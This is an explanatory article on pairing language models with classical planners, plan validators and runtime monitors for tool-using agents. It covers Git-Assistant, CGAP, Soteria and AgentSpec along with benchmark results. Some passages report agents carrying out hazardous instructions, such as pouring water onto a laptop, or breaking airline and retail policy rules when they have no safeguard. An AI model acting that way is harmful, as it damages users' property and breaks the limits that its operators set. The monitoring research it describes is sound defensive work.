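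The scoring is another weakness. GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer matched the reference plan, and when it judged the same GPT-5.4 results three times, the score for one set varied by up to 12 points. That variation is too small to explain a rise from 7 to 100 percent, but it makes Gemini's differences of less than a point meaningless.

A planner can also make results worse if the model has to write the planner's input files. On a set of hard Sokoban puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78 percent alone and only 20 percent with the planner. Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 76 to 68 percent. This is probably because the models were better at solving the puzzles than at describing them in PDDL. Git-Assistant largely avoids this problem because its developers wrote the domain file by hand.

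### Finding the shortest plan

Git-Assistant's planner looks for a shortest plan, which is harder than finding any valid plan. Corrêa and colleagues didn't test language models on finding shortest plans, and they write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage there. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind found an exception in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), which compares Gemini 3 Pro with two planners on large block-stacking problems. One planner used A* with LM-cut and a 60-second limit, as Git-Assistant does, and solved none of the problems in time. Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 blocks.

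Most of these problems can be solved with a simple method, by moving everything above each block in the goal to the table and then building the new tower from the bottom up. A short formula gives the length of the best plan. A model can apply this method directly, while A*, without it, has to search an enormous number of states.

Bohnet and colleagues also made a version in which each tower contained two of the blocks to stack, so the recipe no longer gave the shortest plan. Gemini again solved about 58 percent of the problems, but the share it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21 to 10 percent. Its valid plans were typically 25 to 35 percent longer than necessary. Even 21 percent is much lower than the paper's description of near-perfect precision would suggest.

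The failure of A* on these problems has little bearing on most Git requests, which are far smaller. In Alice's toy problem, A* expands only six or seven states.

### Choosing one action at a time

A coding agent usually runs a command, reads the result and then chooses the next command, rather than writing a whole plan before it starts. This should make planning easier, because the agent can look at the state instead of working it out.

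The benefit of simulating a plan step by step can be small. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of planning with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. In one, the model chose one action at a time, and a simulator carried it out and returned the new state. The model could also list the possible actions and start again at any point. In the other, the model wrote whole plans, and if a plan was invalid, a program prompted it for another without explaining why. Each method had 180 seconds for each of 102 block-stacking problems.

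| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 87 | none |
| Model writes whole plans | 65 | 44,705 |
| Model chooses one action at a time | 68 | 254,796 |

When the model worked step by step, it solved three more problems but used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. Göbel and colleagues suggest that the simulator's feedback was too weak, since it showed whether an action was possible but not whether it brought the goal closer. With one run per problem, the three extra solutions could also be due to chance. Fast Downward ran out of time on 15 problems, though, and the model solved five of those by one method or the other.

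Language models can do worse when they act step by step than when they write a whole plan first. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks described in English and checked every action against hidden PDDL files. When models acted one step at a time, any action whose preconditions didn't hold ended the attempt. GPT-4o, the best of the four, solved 77.5 percent of the solvable tasks when it wrote whole plans, but only 40 percent when it acted step by step.

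The agents could have done at least as well as the models that wrote whole plans, because they had access to the same information and enough calls to write a plan first and then carry it out. But they checked the current state before only 7.3 percent of their actions, even though their instructions advised them to check when unsure. In Git, acting without checking would be like running `git checkout` without first running `git status`.

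Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose older models that don't reason at length, so these success rates are out of date. The result still shows that an agent can have a way to check the state and not use it.

### Recognising that no plan exists

Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, but the models recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9 percent. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible in only one of 1,440 attempts. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did better in an earlier PlanBench study but still recognised only 27 percent of unsolvable block-stacking problems.

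Claude Haiku 4.5 made the opposite mistake in the simulator. It gave up on six problems it judged unsolvable, but at least four were solvable, since the same model found valid plans for them when it wrote whole plans.

Larger models may not improve at recognising impossible requests as quickly as they improve at other parts of planning. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about parts of planning. Larger models and longer reasoning helped with deciding whether an action is possible and what it changes, but barely helped with deciding whether a state or action can ever be reached, which a model must do to recognise an impossible request. The models tested are well below the frontier, so the best models may be better at this.

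Even a correct "no" from a model is unverified unless it comes with a proof, such as the certificates that Dold and colleagues' planner produces. A language model could perhaps write such a certificate too, but none of these studies tried it.

### Reasons to keep the planner

The guarantee that a plan is valid is no longer a strong reason on its own to use a planner, because a validator can provide it for plans from any source. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of Corrêa and colleagues' problems, and the validator VAL caught every invalid plan. However, a validator can't supply a valid plan if the model never finds one, and the planner's other two guarantees still require a planner or another source of proof.

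Planners are also easier to predict than language models. Given enough time and the same files and settings, a planner like the one in Git-Assistant normally returns the same plan. When a problem is too large for it, it runs out of time or memory. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini has a "zone of instability", a range of problem sizes where it solves some problems and fails on others of similar difficulty, which makes its faults harder to trace. If a planner chooses a bad command, a developer can reproduce the mistake and fix it for every later request by correcting the domain file.

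A planner can still help smaller models. In La Malfa and colleagues' PlanBench tests, using one raised GPT-5-mini's average from 76.6 to 91.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 74.7 to 89.7 percent. This matters to anyone who wants to run a small model on their own computers to save money or keep their code private.

Planners also usually need far fewer computing resources. Corrêa and colleagues report that theirs used one processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory. But an assistant like Git-Assistant already needs a language model to understand the request, so a planner saves only the extra reasoning the model would do to plan. It may not save time, since planning added about 15 seconds to Git-Assistant's basic requests.

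A system could send easy problems to the model and only the hard ones to the planner. Debnath and colleagues tested several ways of choosing between the two. Using a general measure of difficulty, the system solved only 23 to 73 percent of problems. The best method, calibrated on 140 of the model's own results, solved 99 to 100 percent. However, the planner alone solved all of them, because the researchers had included only problems that a simple search could solve. Splitting the work is therefore worthwhile only if the planner is slow or often fails.

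Seipp, who co-wrote the study in which Gemini beat the planners, still thinks using a language model as the planner is "rarely the best choice". In the abstract of a talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), he proposes having models build planners instead. Katz, Kokel and colleagues also argue for this approach in *Planning in the LLM Era* (2026). A planner built this way needs little or no help from a language model when it runs. The approach would suit Git well, because Git's basic commands rarely change and one carefully tested planner could serve every user.

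## Planning when a command's output is not known in advance

A PDDL problem file has to list every object that a plan can use. Suppose Alice asks to undo the last commit that changed the login page. `git log` can find that commit, but its identifier can't be listed in the file until the command has run. The same problem is common with office tools and web services. For example, a planner can't include a particular flight in a plan it makes before the flight search has run.

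*Planning for Human-Robot Teaming in Open Worlds* (2010) describes three tempting but flawed ways to plan with missing information. The planner can treat every unknown fact as false, gather all the missing information first, or prepare a branch of the plan for every possible outcome. Git-Assistant gathers the information first, which works because a repository is small and mostly on the programmer's disk, but an agent can't download every airline's timetable before it starts. Preparing for every outcome makes planning time grow exponentially.

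*Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes XII, a planner that ran real commands in Unix. XII treated each fact as true, false or unknown, and some of its actions only gathered information. To print every file in a folder, it planned and ran `ls -a`, which lists the files, and then planned a print command for each one. It also recorded that the list was complete, so it could treat any other file as absent from the folder. Without such records, XII repeated the listing command 16 times in a typical file search. On a set of 22 problems, the records cut the number of executed steps from 724 to 55.

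*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994), by two members of the same group, describes a related program. One of its tools, netfind, looked up a person's computer account but needed the person's city or institution. The program's action model listed that input as a precondition and the account as an effect. If the institution was missing, the planner added a step to find it, for example by searching for a technical report the person had written.

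### Turning tool descriptions into actions

*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the tool catalogs that language models use today. Its system, CGAP, builds a PDDL action for each tool using fixed rules and no language model, whereas Babu and Iyer had a language model write their tool contracts.

CGAP starts from the names of a tool's inputs and outputs, which it calls fields. The catalog always names the inputs. If it doesn't name the outputs, CGAP infers their names from documented links between tools or from the tool's own name. The fact Available(*p*) means some value for field *p* has appeared in the user's messages or in a tool's response.

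For a tool *c*, let In(*c*) be its required inputs and Out(*c*) the outputs it may return. Av(*P*) stands for the facts that every field in the set *P* is available. The action *a*_c then has these preconditions, added facts and deleted facts:

- pre(*a*_c) = Av(In(*c*)) ∪ *K*_pre
- add(*a*_c) = Av(Out(*c*)) ∪ *K*_add
- del(*a*_c) = *K*_del

The *K* sets hold optional rules written by hand, such as the rule that a phone needs cellular service to send a message. Without these rules, no action makes a fact false.

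In the paper's running example, a user wants next Monday's forecast for both Paris and Nice, plus Tuesday's for Nice alone. The request involves three tools.

| Tool | Needs | Makes available |
|---|---|---|
| City lookup | City | Coordinates |
| Date resolution | Day | Date |
| Forecast | Coordinates, date | The forecast |

The state records that coordinates are available, but not whether they belong to Paris or Nice. Shrestha and colleagues chose this because a planner that tracked the values would have to predict what each tool returns. Their planner therefore produces an abstract plan, which gives the tools and their order but no arguments. An older planner, PKS, was similar. According to a report from the robotics project PACO-PLUS, it described actions by how they change the planner's knowledge rather than the world.

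### One goal for each result

A language model reads the request and lists the results the user wants, but not the steps needed to get them. For each result, it names a tool, states the city and day in words, and points to the exact characters in the user's message that support these choices. In the example, it lists three forecasts.

CGAP gives each result *i* its own copy of the forecast action, with the extra effect Success(*i*). The goal is Success(1), Success(2) and Success(3). Only these copies can produce those facts, so a forecast from earlier in the conversation can't count as the answer to a new request. CGAP can still use earlier coordinates as inputs, so if the user later replaces Tuesday with Wednesday, it needs only two more calls, one to find Wednesday's date and one to get the new forecast.

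The planner uses breadth-first search, which examines every state it can reach in one action, then every state it can reach in two, and so on. At first a city and a day are available, so the planner can only look up a city or resolve a date. Once it has done both, all three forecasts are possible. The shortest plan therefore has five actions: one lookup, one date resolution and three forecasts.

Breadth-first search does not estimate how close a state is to the goal, and CGAP stops it after 2,048 states. Each additional independent result doubles the number of combinations of finished and unfinished results. A request for eleven forecasts has 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, so with the few states before the first forecast, the search slightly exceeds the limit. A* with a good heuristic would probably handle such a request easily, since it could favour states with more forecasts done.

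### From five planned actions to seven calls

The five-action plan can't run as written, because Paris and Nice have different coordinates and the request covers two days. A language model has to fill these gaps while the plan runs. At each step it can execute the next action, add supporting calls, or stop and ask the user for help.

| Call | Source of the call |
|---|---|
| 1. Look up Paris | Plan |
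| 2. Find the date of next Monday | Plan |
| 3. Get Monday's forecast for Paris | Plan |
| 4. Look up Nice | Added by the model |
| 5. Get Monday's forecast for Nice | Plan |
| 6. Find the date of Tuesday | Added by the model |
| 7. Get Tuesday's forecast for Nice | Plan |

After the third call, the abstract state still lists coordinates as available, so the planner allows the next forecast. The language model uses the conversation to identify these as the coordinates of Paris, and it proposes a lookup for Nice. A program accepts the proposal only if the added calls, followed by the rest of the plan, form a valid plan from the current state. The model can add up to four calls at a time, but none that deliver a requested result, so it can't drop or reorder forecasts. However, the program can't check whether an added call is necessary, so it would also accept a second lookup for Paris.

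For each argument, the model cites a source, either a passage in the conversation or a field in an earlier response. The program copies the value from there, so the model never writes it. The record of where each value came from is called provenance. The model can also choose a conversion from a fixed list, such as one that changes the format of a date. Because every value must come from a source, the model can't invent coordinates for Nice, though it could still cite the coordinates of Paris by mistake.

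CGAP runs a second check for that kind of mistake after each forecast. Ordinary code confirms that the call used the right tool and valid sources. A language model then compares the call and its result with the request and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "unknown". CGAP marks the result as complete only if the verdict is "supported". Otherwise, it searches for a new plan.

A mistake in a call for a forecast wastes one call, but a mistake can do much more harm when the tool changes something. If the model cites the wrong order number in a call that cancels an order, the verifier finds the mistake only after the shop has cancelled the order. CGAP checks the application's authorization rules before each call, but this may not catch the mistake if the wrong order belongs to the same customer. Shrestha and colleagues leave it to the application to ask for confirmation before calls with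 serious consequences.

### What the proofs cover

Some properties hold whatever the language models propose. Shrestha and colleagues prove that:

- the recorded state satisfies a tool's preconditions before every call;
- every argument comes from a cited source, possibly through an approved conversion, or is a default that the application set;
- every result marked complete has its own successful call, which the verifier accepted;
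- each turn of the conversation ends after at most 32 decisions, provided that every call returns or times out.

There is also a proof that if the search runs out of states without finding a plan, no series of calls that passes CGAP's checks can complete the request. This is not obvious, because the language model can add calls that the planner never considered.

The proof compares the state that CGAP records with the state that the action model predicts after the same successful calls. CGAP records a field as available only if the tool's action lists it as an output. It always removes the facts that the action deletes, and a failed call adds nothing. Every fact in the recorded state is therefore also in the predicted state, so any call that was possible during execution was also possible in the model. This means that every successful execution corresponds to a valid abstract plan, and that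 no execution can succeed if no such plan exists.

As with Git-Assistant, a proof that a request is impossible is only as reliable as the action model. If one tool returns "lat" and another requires "latitude", CGAP treats them as different fields unless someone has recorded that they mean the same thing, so it could wrongly conclude that an easy request is impossible. A search that stops at the 2,048-state limit doesn't show whether a plan exists. Proofs of impossibility and searches that reached the limit together ended 11 percent of turns, but Shrestha and colleagues don't report how many were proofs.

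The proofs also do not cover many of the models' judgments. A model can misread the request, cite a value for the wrong city, or accept a wrong result as correct. The final reply to the user is free text, and no check ensures that it matches what happened. Shrestha and colleagues did not measure how often any of these errors occurs.

### Results on four benchmarks

They tested CGAP with three fairly small models against a plain agent, in which the same model calls tools in a loop until it is ready to reply. The four benchmarks test different things:

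- ToolSandbox simulates a user and a set of tools, including phone settings that affect one another. Its score measures how closely the agent's actions match a list of milestones.
- ComplexFuncBench has travel requests that need several calls, such as finding a hotel and then a car.
- BFCL multi-turn checks the calls made and the final state of a simulated system after a conversation.
- τ²-bench retail has a simulated customer who wants to cancel, change, return or exchange orders. The final database has to match the correct one.

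The table gives the plain agent's score first and CGAP's second, in percent.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | 52.3 → 81.2 | 58.6 → 83.1 | 72.4 → 86.3 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 47.6 → 58.0 | 53.2 → 64.0 | 60.8 → 66.0 |
| BFCL multi-turn | 34.0 → 52.0 | 48.0 → 62.0 | 56.5 → 62.5 |
| τ²-bench retail | 47.4 → 61.4 | 33.3 → 44.7 | 64.9 → 73.7 |

CGAP did better in every case, by up to 28.9 points. With gpt-oss-20b it also used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens, but the extra computation explains little of the gain. When the plain agent used a similar number of tokens to check its own work, it improved by only 3 to 6 points.

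The largest improvement was on ToolSandbox tasks where one setting depends on another. For example, the agent has to turn off low-battery mode before it can turn on cellular service, and it needs cellular service to send a message. On these tasks, gpt-oss-20b scored 62.8 percent alone and 98.4 percent with CGAP. However, Shrestha and colleagues had written these dependencies into the action model by hand. When they put the same rules in the prompt of the model alone, it scored 79.6 percent. Knowing the rules therefore accounts for about half of the improvement.

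CGAP helped the strongest of the three models least, and none is close to the best available now. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.9 percent on τ²-bench retail. The scoring methods differ, so that figure isn't directly comparable with CGAP's 73.7 percent, but it suggests that a leading model would have much less to gain from CGAP.

### How much of the gain comes from planning

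Shrestha and colleagues replaced or removed parts of CGAP one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows how much gpt-oss-20b's score changed each time, in percentage points.

| Change to CGAP | ToolSandbox | ComplexFuncBench | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model writes the abstract plan | −16.8 | −4.4 | −10.0 | −7.9 |
| Dependency graph replaces search | −3.1 | −0.4 | +0.5 | −1.8 |
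| No provenance | −5.4 | −3.6 | −5.0 | −5.3 |
| No verifier | −2.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −2.6 |

Letting the language model write the plan hurt performance the most. The model had the same goals, state and actions as the planner, and one chance to correct an invalid plan. With gpt-oss-20b, 23 percent of turns still ended with an invalid plan, compared with 4 percent for GPT-5 mini. Allowing more corrections might have narrowed the gap. But even on tasks where gpt-oss-20b never produced an invalid plan, CGAP with search scored 9.8 points higher, partly because the model's valid plans contained extra or badly ordered steps.

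With GPT-5 mini, replacing model-written plans with search changed scores by −0.1 to +4.8 points, and only the ToolSandbox difference was clearly more than chance. This fits the evidence that stronger models need less help with planning.

The dependency graph did almost as well as search. It starts from the requested results, works backwards to find which tools supply the missing inputs, and puts each supplier before the tool that needs it. It ignores facts that an action makes false, but this had no effect on three of the benchmarks because their action models contained no such facts. On the ToolSandbox tasks with dependent settings, where one call can switch off something that a later call needs, it scored 8.9 points lower than search.

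Git is much more like those ToolSandbox tasks. All six actions in Alice's toy model make some fact false. A planner that ignored this would return the five-action shortcut that LM-cut uses for its estimate. That shortcut fails because Alice's changes are still in the stash, so there is nothing to commit. CGAP's fields would not be enough for Git either. They could record that `git log` supplies a commit identifier, but not that feature_1 is behind while feature_2 is up to date, so someone would have to add such facts by hand.

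### When to make a new plan

CGAP keeps its plan until a call fails, a required output is missing, the verifier rejects a result, or the rest of the plan is no longer valid. It then searches again. Brafman and Shani (2014) used a similar approach in SDR, a planner without a language model. SDR turns a problem with unknown facts into an ordinary planning problem, follows the resulting plan for as long as this is safe, and then plans again.

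The alternative is to revise the plan after every observation. *PilotRL* (2025) compares different intervals between plan updates for a small language model in BabyAI, a simulated world in which an agent follows instructions. When the model updated its plan every five steps instead of every step, its success rate fell by about 15 percent, and it took longer to finish. However, the model had been trained to update at every step, which may have put the longer intervals at a disadvantage.

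More frequent planning isn't always better. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent in a cooperative game that made a new plan only when its partner's behaviour contradicted its expectations. In one setting, it replanned twice per game on average and earned a reward of 1,533. An agent that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times and earned 1,490, while one that used a language model to decide at each point whether to replan did so 119 times and earned 1,480. Success in that game depended on noticing the few observations that made the old plan wrong.

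A call can succeed and still make the rest of the plan wrong. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues built a travel assistant in which a planner decides what to book and a language-model agent chooses the actual flight or hotel. If the planned hotel is over budget, the agent may book another one. The system must then update its PDDL file and plan the remaining bookings around the new hotel. If two bookings clash in time, it discards the later one and tries again. It cannot yet handle cases where nothing affordable is left, which might require cancelling earlier bookings. The paper presents the system as a demonstration and gives no success rates.

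Replanning works best when the agent can recover from its mistakes. Bonet and Geffner prove in *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning* that their method is sound and complete for a restricted class of problems, but only if the state space is connected. Roughly, this means that no action can leave the agent in a state it can't recover from. Golden and colleagues had already run into this limit in 1994, because the Unix command `rm` deletes files permanently. An agent that must act to learn may make its goal impossible before it knows enough to avoid doing so.

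### Acting on guesses

When information is missing, an agent can also guess it and plan all the way to the goal. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares this aggressive strategy with a conservative one, in which the model plans only as far as its observations allow. In one test, a game with nine rooms, the model knew which room held a coin but not how the rooms connected. In some runs, the aggressive agents also received statistics about the layouts, for example that one room was west of another 83 percent of the time.

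The table shows averages for three models that wrote their own plans, each tested on 100 layouts. A failed attempt is one that ends in a move the game rejects. All the strategies solved nearly every layout.

| Strategy | Failed attempts | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, no statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Aggressive at first, conservative after failures, with statistics | 1.1 | 2.9 |

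Guessing without statistics saved less than one call per layout and caused almost three failures. With statistics, it saved nearly two calls but still failed far more often than the conservative strategy. The statistics were unusually reliable because Huang and colleagues had calculated them from the same 100 layouts.

They also tested models that wrote PDDL for a planner. The conservative version followed the design in *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), in which the model describes only what it has observed, plans towards an intermediate goal such as an unexplored room, and then extends the description. The aggressive version wrote its guesses into the problem file as facts. Standard PDDL cannot express that a door is probably there, so the planner treated guesses and observations alike. Some models made this worse.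 Gemini 3 Flash, for example, contradicted known facts more often with the statistics, and in some cases it added back a connection that it had already found to be missing.

In the conservative version, about 96 percent of DeepSeek-Flash's failures occurred because its updated PDDL still listed the agent in the room where it had started. Git-Assistant avoids such mistakes because ordinary code reads the current branch from Git. In a second test, on household tasks, the conservative PDDL writers failed slightly more often than the aggressive ones, so caution about unknown facts didn't make up for poor formal descriptions.

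Huang and colleagues recommend the conservative strategy when failures are harmful or irreversible. Their failure counts don't measure such harm, though, because a rejected move leaves the agent where it was. A rejected `git push` is also harmless, but Git would carry out a forced push even if Alice's guess about the branch were wrong.

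## Verifying plans that the language model writes

In Git-Assistant and CGAP, a planner chooses the steps. Alternatively, the language model can write the whole plan, and a checking program either accepts it or reports what is wrong so that the model can try again. This suits models that already plan fairly well, because checking a plan takes far less computing than finding one. To check Alice's six actions, a program tests each action's preconditions once and computes six new states, without considering the other plans she might have followed.

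### A validator in the loop

The usual checker for PDDL plans is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, say they first built it for a planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. VAL accepts or rejects a plan and can also suggest repairs. According to the program's web page, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, it works out which facts would have to change for a failed precondition to hold. If Alice's plan began with checkout, VAL would advise making `(dirty)` false, but it wouldn't suggest an action to do that, so whoever wrote the plan would still have to think of stash. Howey and colleagues developed this feature for people planning space operations, who would write a plan, read VAL's report, fix the plan and submit it again.

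In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) replace the human planner with a language model. In their LLM-Modulo design, the model proposes a plan, several critics examine it, and a controller combines their objections into the next prompt. Critics that judge correctness must be reliable programs such as VAL, but a language model may judge softer matters such as style. The feedback can be just "try again", one error, a full list of errors or a suggested change.

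With VAL as the critic, the model solved 82 percent of a set of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds. At the time, GPT-4 solved about a third of such problems in one attempt. When the researchers disguised the names of blocks and actions, the model and VAL together solved only about 10 percent, because the model rarely wrote a plausible plan for VAL to check.

The checker also has to be more reliable than the model. In graph-colouring tests, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers than when it kept its first answer, because it rejected correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

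Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that the title's claim that language models can't plan is out of date, but the loop doesn't depend on that claim. A better model just needs fewer rounds. Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that a planner can only handle problems that someone can express in its notation, while a critic can be any program that finds errors in a plan.

### Rules for an airline's agent

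Customer service tasks don't fit PDDL well. Whether an airline's agent should cancel a booking depends on what the booking system returns, so the plan needs branches, but VAL checks a fixed sequence. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name, built at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, that checks branching plans for such tasks against two kinds of specification.

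A tool contract covers a single tool, with a precondition that restricts the inputs and a postcondition that describes the outputs. For example, a payment tool's precondition might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and its postcondition might specify that the tool returns a confirmation number.

A policy rule covers the order of calls and the data that passes between them. One airline policy allows a cancellation only if the customer hasn't yet flown any part of the trip. Soteria expresses it as a formula about the trace, the record of every call with its arguments and result:

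∀*c* : Cancel. ∃*d* : NoFlown. *d* ≺ *c* ∧ *d*.reservation = *c*.reservation ∧ *d*.result = true

In words, every call *c* that cancels a reservation must be preceded (≺) by a call *d* to the tool that checks for flown flights. Call *d* must concern the same reservation and return "true", meaning that no flights have been flown.

Another example rule requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the agent can't make up a figure. CGAP's record of where each argument came from serves a similar purpose.

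### A cancellation plan with a missing step

Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. In a simplified version of the policy, the agent may do this if no flights have been flown and the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The language model writes a plan as a set of states in a small programming language. Each state has a condition, called a guard, that decides which branch to take, and each branch contains at most one call.

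| State | Call | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Get the reservation | Go to "Check age" |
| Check age | Compute the hours since booking | Go to "Decide" |
| Decide | None | If 24 hours or less, go to "Cancel"; otherwise refuse |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Finish |

The plan never checks whether any flights have already been flown. Soteria translates the plan, the contracts and the rules into statements for Dafny, a program verifier, which tries to prove that the statements hold whatever the tools return. To make this possible, Soteria works out what must be true whenever the plan reaches a given state. At "Cancel", for instance, the lookup has returned a reservation that satisfies the lookup's postcondition, and the booking is at most 24 hours old. Dafny then makes three checks.

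**Contracts.** The precondition of every call must follow from what is known at that point in the plan.

**Progress.** Every state must be reachable, and at least one branch must always be open. The guards in this plan cover every possible number of hours. If the model had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would leave the agent with no open branch, and Dafny would reject the plan.

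**Policy.** At every possible ending, including a refusal, all the rules must hold for the calls made on the way there.

For the policy check, Soteria adds a step counter, a log of the calls to each tool that the rules mention, and a record of which outputs each variable came from. These exist only in the proof. The rule about flown flights becomes a requirement that every entry in the cancellation log has an entry in the flown-check log with a lower step number, the same reservation and the result "true".

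On the path that ends in a cancellation, the first log has one entry and the second has none, so the proof fails. Soteria rejects the plan and returns the name of the broken rule to the model before the agent has called any tool.

The repaired plan must make the missing call and branch on the answer, refusing the cancellation if a flight has been flown. The branch is needed because the rule requires the answer "true", and Dafny has to allow for "false" as well. The model gets up to eight attempts. If none passes every check, Soteria keeps the plan that came closest and warns the model about the rules that remain unproven.

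None of the three checks compares the plan with the customer's request, so a plan that looks up the booking and always refuses would pass. The proof also relies on accurate contracts, and it doesn't work for plans with loops.

### Reusing procedures

Soteria keeps a library of sub-plans for standard procedures that an agent will need many times, such as an airline's cancellation procedure. Each sub-plan has already passed the checks and has its own contract. If a customer wants to cancel and get a refund, the model writes a short plan that calls the cancellation sub-plan and then the refund sub-plan, as if they were tools.

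Dafny checks the short plan using only the contracts of its parts, which keeps the proof small. He and colleagues compared planning with and without the library, using GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks. Soteria makes a new plan each time the customer writes.

| | Without sub-plans | With sub-plans |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of states in a plan | 11 | 8 |
| Plans proved on the first attempt | 23.3% | 48.5% |
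| Plans proved within the retry limit | 38 of 60 | 65 of 68 |

The kind of failure also changed with sub-plans. Without them, the model often kept breaking the same policy rule across attempts, because complying meant redesigning the plan. With them, most of the remaining failures were syntax errors in the plan, which are easier to fix from an error message.

### Checking each call as it runs

A proof about a plan is useful only if the agent follows the plan, and Soteria doesn't force it to by default. The model carrying out the task sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results come in, but it can call any tool. If the customer also asks about reservation RES456, for example, the agent can look it up even though the plan contains no such step. Soteria also has a strict mode that allows only planned calls, but it would block this harmless lookup.

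A runtime monitor enforces the rules when the agent departs from the plan or when Dafny couldn't prove that the plan follows them. Before each call, the monitor checks the tool's precondition, adds the proposed call to the trace and tests every rule that the call could break. If a rule fails, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason. For example, an agent that tries to cancel RES123 before checking for flown flights gets a message telling it to check first. Once that check has returned "true", the monitor allows the cancellation.

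These tests use actual values instead of proofs, so they take negligible time compared with the language model. After the call, the monitor checks the result against the postcondition. If the result doesn't satisfy it, the contract was wrong and Soteria stops the task, but the call has already run.

Earlier systems used a monitor without a verified plan. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, asks the user. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider. A rule for Git could be triggered by a forced push, check whether the branch is behind and, if it is, ask Alice before going ahead.

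Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot that was told to do hazardous things, such as pour water onto a laptop. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79 percent of these instructions, depending on the type of hazard. The rules stopped it from carrying out any of them and lowered its success on safe tasks only from 59 to 54 percent. However, the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the test doesn't show how well such rules catch hazards that nobody foresaw. OpenAI's o1 also wrote rules for a coding agent after seeing a tenth of the cases, and those rules caught 87 percent of the risky code in the rest.

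*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) requires an agent always to follow hard rules but lets it break soft ones, such as a rule against too casual a tone, if it soon recovers. Formally, an agent satisfies its contract if, with probability at least *p*, its deviations stay within a tolerance δ and it recovers within *k* steps. In 1,980 sessions with seven models, agents complied with the hard rules 88 to 100 percent of the time. Allowing for recovery is reasonable for tone, but it doesn't help when an action can't be undone, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

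### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on three sets of tasks. Two of them, with 114 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, come from τ²-bench, the set of simulated customer conversations that CGAP's developers also used. The third has 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with many tools. These tasks involve terminals, files and documents, and each starts from a single request, with no conversation.

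Four language models attempted every task once with Soteria and once with each of four alternatives:

- the policy in the prompt and no other safeguard;
- NeMo Guardrails, set up so that the same language model judges each call before it runs;
- AgentSpec, with the researchers' translation of Soteria's rules;
- Agent Behavioral Contracts.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without breaking a rule. The first number in each cell is the best result among the four alternatives, and the second is Soteria's result.

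| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

Soteria was better in every case and had no violations. On the airline tasks, it also raised the share of tasks that Opus completed, with or without violations, from 64 percent with no safeguard to 88 percent.

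Part of the reason is that Opus went ahead with changes more often when it had a plan. In one retail task, a customer wanted to exchange an item. Without a plan, Opus made 11 calls, several of them repeats, to identify the customer, the order and the product, and then transferred the customer to a human. With Soteria, it completed the exchange in 11 calls. Without a safeguard, Opus made the expected kind of change in only 57 percent of the retail tasks that required a change to the database.

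Opus may have been hesitant partly because the researchers set the models' reasoning effort to "low". Without a safeguard, it completed 53.5 percent of the retail tasks, far below the 91.9 percent that LLM Stats lists for it. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but some of Soteria's improvement may come from making the model think ahead, which the model might have done without Soteria if it had been allowed more reasoning.

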